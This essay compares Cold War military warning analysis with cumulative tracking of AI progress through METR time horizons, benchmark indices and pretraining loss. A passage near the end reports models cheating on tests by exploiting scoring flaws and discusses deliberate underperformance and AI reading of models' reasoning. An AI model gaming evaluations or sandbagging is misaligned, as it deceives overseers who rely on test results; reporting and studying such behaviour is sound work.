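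In practice the two failures are hard to separate, because disbelief affects what goes into the file. Frank Denny, who directed the National Indications Center in the early 1960s, argued that people who consider an attack inconceivable will not recognise an activity as preparation for it. In that case, he wrote, "there has not even been a beginning of the cumulative process".

The US had little intelligence on Korea before the North attacked the South in June 1950, partly because of what people already believed. By March, US Army intelligence was correctly reporting that the North could attack at any time, but added that it did not expect an attack for the time being. The US government had decided that South Korea was not essential to its military position, so collectors gave the country low priority, and even analysts who expected an attack saw little urgency in saying so.

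Better files are therefore only a partial remedy. An analyst with a complete chronology may still explain away the evidence in it, as many did in the summer of 1968. But a colleague who disagrees can at least point to particular entries.

Failures to act are a separate matter, and some cases that look like failures to act were not. The United States had no military response to make in Hungary or Czechoslovakia, so better warning would mainly have reduced the political shock. A working group on intelligence reform, whose 1996 report Davis summarises, proposed judging warning by whether the country was at an appropriate level of readiness, even if the attack came as a surprise. By that standard, Korea in November 1950 was the worst failure on the American list, although a warning existed.

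### Insiders, hindsight and missing cases

Most of the detail about the Cold War cases comes from Grabo, who took part in the arguments she describes. Her account gives one side of the disputes with order-of-battle specialists, and a specialist might have described the reported divisions that turned out not to exist. She says that in crises the most nearly correct judgement has often come from a minority of analysts. This may be true, but she does not count the minorities who were wrong, and few people would have had reason to remember them.

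She writes that even people who worked on a crisis tend to think afterwards that they saw things more clearly than they did. Agency reviews often set out detailed facts as though analysts had known them at the time, and she suspects that this sometimes served to justify budgets. Some reports can never be classified as relevant or irrelevant. The link between the Soviet readiness announcement of September 1962 and the arrival of the missiles now seems obvious, but it is still only probable.

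The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Ikani points out that researchers have concentrated on isolated failures, and Davis found that the CIA also drew its lessons mostly from failures. A study of surprise attacks will nearly always find earlier signs, because preparing an attack produces them. But such a study cannot show how often similar signs appeared and no attack followed.

Suppose large build-ups come before 9 of 10 attacks, but also occur in 30 crises that end without an attack. Only 9 of the 39 build-ups, or 23 percent, are followed by an attack. A researcher who studies only the attacks will find a build-up before 90 percent of them and may conclude that build-ups are an excellent guide. Grabo writes that massive build-ups are "occasionally" not followed by military action and that the odds of action are high. She may be right, but she doesn't count the build-ups that ended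 without military action.

US intelligence went on alert briefly after Stalin's death in 1953 in case his successors did something hostile, but they turned out to be somewhat less aggressive than he had been. Several officers expected a Soviet attack on China in 1969 that never came. These cases and the Romanian one show that false alarms happened, but they are too few and too thinly described to estimate how often.

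Grabo offers a rough test that allows for quiet endings. She asks whether the leaders are committed to a goal, whether force could achieve it, whether they have or are building the necessary strength, whether their political options have run out, and whether the risk is tolerable. If every answer is yes, an attack is likely. She applies the questions to five cases:

| Case | Answers | What happened |
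|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, 1968 | All yes | Invasion |
| Israel and its Arab neighbours, 1967 | All yes, though less clearly | Israel attacked |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A firm yes only on commitment | No war |
| Egypt and Israel, 1973 | Capability and risk appeared to be against it | Egypt attacked |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Not a clear yes, because the risk was extremely high | The Soviet Union sent the missiles |

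The test gives the right answer in the first three cases and the wrong one in the other two. Grabo knew all five outcomes when she applied it. Egypt and Cuba show why the method depends on understanding the adversary. President Sadat judged that an attack could bring Egypt political gains even if it failed militarily, and the Soviet leaders badly misjudged how the United States would react to the missiles.

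One of Grabo's arguments makes her claim difficult to refute. A state may prepare an attack and then call it off because its opponent gives way, as the United States did in October 1962 when the Soviet Union agreed to remove its missiles. Grabo says that analysts who had inferred that the United States was willing to attack would still have been right. That is reasonable in this case because there is good evidence of what the leaders were considering. But if analysts may explain every predicted attack that doesn't happen in the same way, no false alarm will count against them.

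The historical cases show that accumulated evidence could have improved some judgements, most clearly in Korea before October 1950 and in Czechoslovakia in early August 1968. To learn how often it would do so, someone would have to keep complete files on many tense situations, including those that subsided, and record the judgements made at the time.

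## Tracking AI capabilities cumulatively

Few people keep complete files on military crises that came to nothing, but the public record on AI is much fuller. Outside testers measure many of the leading models and publish the results whether or not anyone finds them alarming. Readers can therefore compare what people concluded from a single release with what the whole series of releases showed.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, keeps the best-known series. It measures each AI model's time horizon, which is the length of task, based on how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six weeks newer than another should have a horizon about 30 percent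 longer, and one a year newer should have a horizon about ten times as long.

A 30 percent gain in time horizon is hard to distinguish from measurement error. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 138 minutes, with a confidence interval from 68 to 281. Some of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects every model tested on them, so comparisons between two models are more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, someone who compares each new model only with the last one could find no clear improvement eight times in a year in which horizons grow tenfold.

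### GPT-5 compared with o3 and GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the discussion site LessWrong, reported METR's estimate that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take people 2 hours 17 minutes. The estimate was 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous record holder, Grok 4, and 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the figure had risen only from 20 minutes to 25. One commenter called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario in which growth keeps speeding up, and predicted that GPT-5 would be the biggest release of the year. Another pointed out that scores on a programming test were also well below the scenario's path.

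These were fair criticisms of an aggressive forecast, but they provide little evidence of how fast AI was improving. The table compares GPT-5 with both o3 and GPT-4, using METR's original tasks and an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 1.60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 2.65 |

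GPT-5's horizon was about 1.5 times o3's and 26 times GPT-4's. On the index, the step from o3 to GPT-5 made up about an eighth of the gain since GPT-4 and took about an eighth of the time, a little under 4 months out of 29. So GPT-5 was almost exactly on the trend since GPT-4, and it disappointed people who had expected a jump.

Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, considered both GPT-5's release and the longer trend. He saw no very large jump, although developers had greatly scaled up training. But horizons had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, so progress was perhaps 50 percent faster than before. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was out by the end of November, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, twice GPT-5's.

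### How METR builds a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the method. METR wrote a set of software tasks, 228 in the version the paper covers, each with instructions and a program that scores the answer. METR timed engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts, and averaged the times of the successful attempts to get the task's "human time". For 29 percent of the tasks, too few people succeeded or METR had no valid timings, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

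Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here a is higher for more capable models, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time t for which log₂(t) = a/b.

GPT-5's two published figures, 137 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, give a curve with a b of about 0.57 and an a of about 4.0. On that curve, GPT-5 would complete about 86 percent of 15-minute tasks, 39 percent of four-hour tasks and 26 percent of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, rather than dropping to zero at a horizon of about two hours. METR's calculation ignores how long the model itself takes.

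The human times are a weak point because a few engineers' timings are used to estimate each task's difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, because multiplying all horizons by the same factor does not change the ratios between them. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate. However, METR may have recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which could distort the trend itself.

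Equal multiples of a time horizon also do not always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was already within that 2-to-30-minute range, and a little over half of the doublings between its horizon and GPT-5's were below 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

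### Combining many tests into one index

Most AI tests become useless within months or a few years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 percent. The research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind worked on a way to join such tests into a longer series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave every model a capability, C, and every test a difficulty, D, and assumed that

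score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

The slope, s, describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent.

The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose two tests both have a slope of 2, and the easier one has a difficulty of 1. Model A scores 50 percent on the easier test, so its capability is 1. Model B scores 88 percent on the same test, so its capability is 2. B also scores 50 percent on the harder test, so that test's difficulty is 2. Model C takes only the harder test and scores 88 percent, so its capability is 3. A and C can be compared because B took both tests. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests this way, leaving out models with results on three tests or fewer.

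The best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The calculation does not use release dates, so the steady rise is not built into the method. Ho and colleagues also found that the index explained about 85 percent of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons. This agreement is reassuring, but both measures lean towards programming and reasoning, so it is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures would be.

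A single number also hides differences between models. Claude models did better than the index predicted on a programming test and worse on one involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. If a developer focuses on what the tests cover, its models' index scores will rise faster than their general usefulness.

Ho and colleagues then used the index to raise an alarm when progress accelerates. In simulations where the pace suddenly doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38 percent of the simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, enough to raise an analyst's probability of an acceleration from 20 percent to about 40 percent. Ho and colleagues accordingly treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

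On the real data, they found a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This was an increase by a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 they had set for an alarm, so an office that applied the rule strictly would have reported nothing. Someone who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, because developers were about to introduce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

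### Breaks in the record

Once models can complete nearly every task in a set, the set no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a revision released in January 2026, doubled the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but only 5 of those 31 had human timings. By METR's February 2026 progress report, even the larger set was nearly exhausted. Timing people on long tasks is expensive. For two people to attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

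When models can complete nearly all the tasks in a test set, their measured results depend more on the statistical methods used. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent, with a smaller effect on older models. Such a correction can change the apparent pace of progress without any change in the models.

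New tasks have the same effect. The January revision added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. METR then re-estimated the horizons of models it had already measured.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

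GPT-5's time horizon is 26 times GPT-4's on the original tasks and 61 times on the revised ones. The revision also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the revised set was better, but that it probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measured a slightly different trend.

Comparing the first figures in the series directly with the latest can therefore mislead. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. Together, these figures imply a 27-fold gain in 20 months, or a doubling every 4.2 months. Kinniment and colleagues report a faster doubling time of 3.6 months, but the change of tasks could account for the entire difference.

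No single factor can convert the old figures to the new ones, because the January revision lowered GPT-4's figure and raised GPT-5's. The best remedy is to run old models on the new tasks, but METR could do this for only 14 of 33 models in January. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, and some needed different software to run. AI testers therefore can't always go back and test an old model, whereas a military analyst can reread an old report at any time.

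Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how a break makes forecasts harder to check. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. She did not take the figure literally, but in March she called her forecast much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her January forecast. Because the newer tasks are harder, though, the same models might have scored higher on the old ones, and nobody can tell whether her January forecast or her March correction was more accurate.

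Some models are missing from the record. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its ongoing record, METR warns that it may measure some releases late or skip them because its capacity is limited. Public tests generally begin when a model is nearly ready for release, and by then developers may have been using stronger models for months.

### What the pretraining-loss record showed

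In November 2026 OpenAI published a series that outsiders could not have compiled. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its loss, also known as log-perplexity, is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the text that really came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should share this measure and use it to set common safety standards.

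According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 had begun producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next piece of text rose from 37 to 40 to 47 percent across the three models. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

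Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the 13 models in the series, which OpenAI had tested on one fixed set of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

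A reader who saw only the latest loss could not notice the change of pace. But the exact size of the change is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces after GPT-4, which may make older and newer losses hard to compare. OpenAI also acknowledged that the set of test code was small.

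Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. A possible explanation is gw's argument (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up around March 2026 by combining the accumulated research in one model. Anthropic's series fits this explanation to some extent. According to Techkoll, METR thought that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had never flattened out as OpenAI's had.

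If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog of improvements runs out, whereas it should keep falling fast if AI is now speeding up the research itself. More measurements will help decide between these explanations if OpenAI keeps publishing results on the same test set.

### Series that disagree

The loss series would have been a poor guide on its own. It was nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, while time horizons on METR's original tasks rose from about five minutes to nearly five hours. Developers made most of that progress after pretraining, with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch AI's current index.

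In 2026 the disagreement reversed. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's showed a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested that this may be because models also differ in how well they use a long written answer to work on a problem. Progress in that skill can raise test scores when the loss hardly moves, and slower progress could hide a gain from pretraining.

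Combining developers in one trend can also hide changes. The comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun under a pseudonym in 2024, separated the index by developer. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once and then led the field for a time. Someone who heard about both accelerations might think the whole field was moving four times as fast as before, when the best available models had sped up only once.

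Analysts disagree about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment that METR made in autumn 2026 with access to confidential material. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply applied reinforcement learning on a large scale later than OpenAI did. He argues that coding assistants were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so they aren't needed to explain Anthropic's very similar one a year later.

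The kind of task matters too. Epoch AI analyzed four measures and found acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning because correct answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

### Thresholds and standing reviews

Several AI developers have published lists of capabilities that would oblige them to take precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set "High" and "Critical" levels for biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies. These thresholds resemble an indicator list because developers write them in advance and then test for them. Unlike an indicator, which is only something for analysts to look for, a threshold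 also comes with a commitment by the developer to respond.

Developers who rely on thresholds can miss gradual change if they compare each model only with its predecessor, because the baseline moves with every release. Suppose a company orders a full safety review whenever a model's horizon is at least double its predecessor's, and every six weeks it releases a model with a horizon 30 percent longer. It would never order a review, although horizons would grow about tenfold in a year. If it instead compared each new model with the last one it had reviewed, it would order a review at every third release.

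Pachocki proposed limits based partly on loss. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would promise not to pass a given level until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but objects that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that such a limit would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, despite its own safety problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

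Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this gap from models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the pace of progress. Grabo's objection to ticking off items applies here, since one measure can stay below its limit while others change rapidly.

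Some public bodies review the evidence independently of product launches. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since 2023, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across two years of its tests. METR now runs its tasks on Inspect, software the institute developed. The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in January 2025, followed by shorter updates that autumn and a second edition in February 2026.

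These reviews come closer than release-day coverage to the periodic rereading that Grabo wanted, but they are not independent of the series above. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, calls METR's chart a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. A trend that appears in both the chart and the report is therefore mostly a single piece of evidence.

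Testing organisations also face pressure similar to the daily deadlines of current intelligence. Each model release brings requests for a quick result, while recalculating old figures or writing harder tasks can wait. METR warns that it may skip some releases, which suggests that it does not always give the newest model priority, but skipping releases also leaves gaps in the series.

### How AI differs from a military build-up

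Military warning analysts try to find out whether a government has decided to attack, but analysts tracking AI often have no such decision to find. A model can become capable of helping with a cyberattack without anyone intending harm, and its developer may learn this only by testing it. Analysts can still find decisions in a chronology, such as OpenAI's return to large-scale pretraining, but these are usually commercial, and the companies may announce them.

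A warning that AI is becoming dangerous is harder to judge than a forecast of an invasion, which is wrong if the troops go home. The AI warning has no obvious date on which it fails, so forecasters need to name a measurable result in advance, as Cotra did with her figure of 24 hours.

Testers have an advantage over Grabo because they can usually repeat an experiment. If a result looks odd, METR can give the model the same task ten more times, whereas analysts could observe the Soviet Union's summer mobilisation only once. The tests are also public enough that statisticians such as Nguyen and Fithian could reanalyse the data and challenge METR's methods.

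But the most informative evidence often belongs to the developers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing. Pachocki similarly acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's losses would show competitors where the company stood. A company may withhold evidence mainly to keep it from rivals, not to surprise an enemy as a government hiding its mobilisation does, but the public analyst faces much the same gap in the evidence.

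As a result, outsiders may learn about a change long after it happened. The table orders three changes the way Grabo ordered her chronologies.

| Happened | Change | Published |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | The best models begin to improve about twice as fast on the combined index | December 2025, though METR reported signs of it in March 2025 |
| About October 2025 | Anthropic's models begin to improve about twice as fast | METR's assessment, November 2026 |
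| February 2026 | OpenAI's loss begins to fall about seven times as fast | November 2026 |

The last two both became news in November, although they began about four months apart at different companies. A reader who followed only the headlines could have mistaken them for one sudden event. Part of the delay was unavoidable, because a change in slope is visible only after several more models. But OpenAI could have seen its own models' losses as each one finished training.

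Outsiders also rely on developers to explain how they prepared a model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a checklist that OpenAI completed before GPT-5's release. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

Deception can come from the model as well as from its developer. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, or get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it used AI to read the model's written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but found many cases of cheating. Testers who keep the reasoning as well as the scores can later search it for kinds of cheating they did not know about at the time.

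### Capability and its effects

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan raised a broader objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how soon society feels the effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations. A hospital has to test a new system, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes, and a longer time horizon does not shorten those steps much. On this view, analysts with a perfect record of capabilities could still badly misjudge when the consequences will arrive.

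They also see a growing gap between work with checkable answers and work without them. METR's November 2026 update gives some support for this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI tests, METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is a reason to track hard-to-score tasks separately, but it doesn't mean progress on them has stopped, since Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on such tasks.

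The objection is strongest for effects that depend on many cautious institutions. It is weaker inside an AI company, where the people who build a model can start using it the same day and have a strong incentive to. If METR is right that AI already explains most of Anthropic's acceleration, AI capabilities are having a large effect there, whether or not the rest of the economy has adapted. An attacker who uses a model to find software flaws also does not have to wait for an organisation to adapt.

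A cumulative record for AI therefore needs to track use and control as well as capability. Lorica suggests tracking AI's share of the research and engineering behind new models, and whether people's ability to monitor these systems is improving. Neither has a measure as well established as the time horizon, and developers hold most of the data for both. If developers began recording both now, even roughly, later analysts would at least have a baseline.
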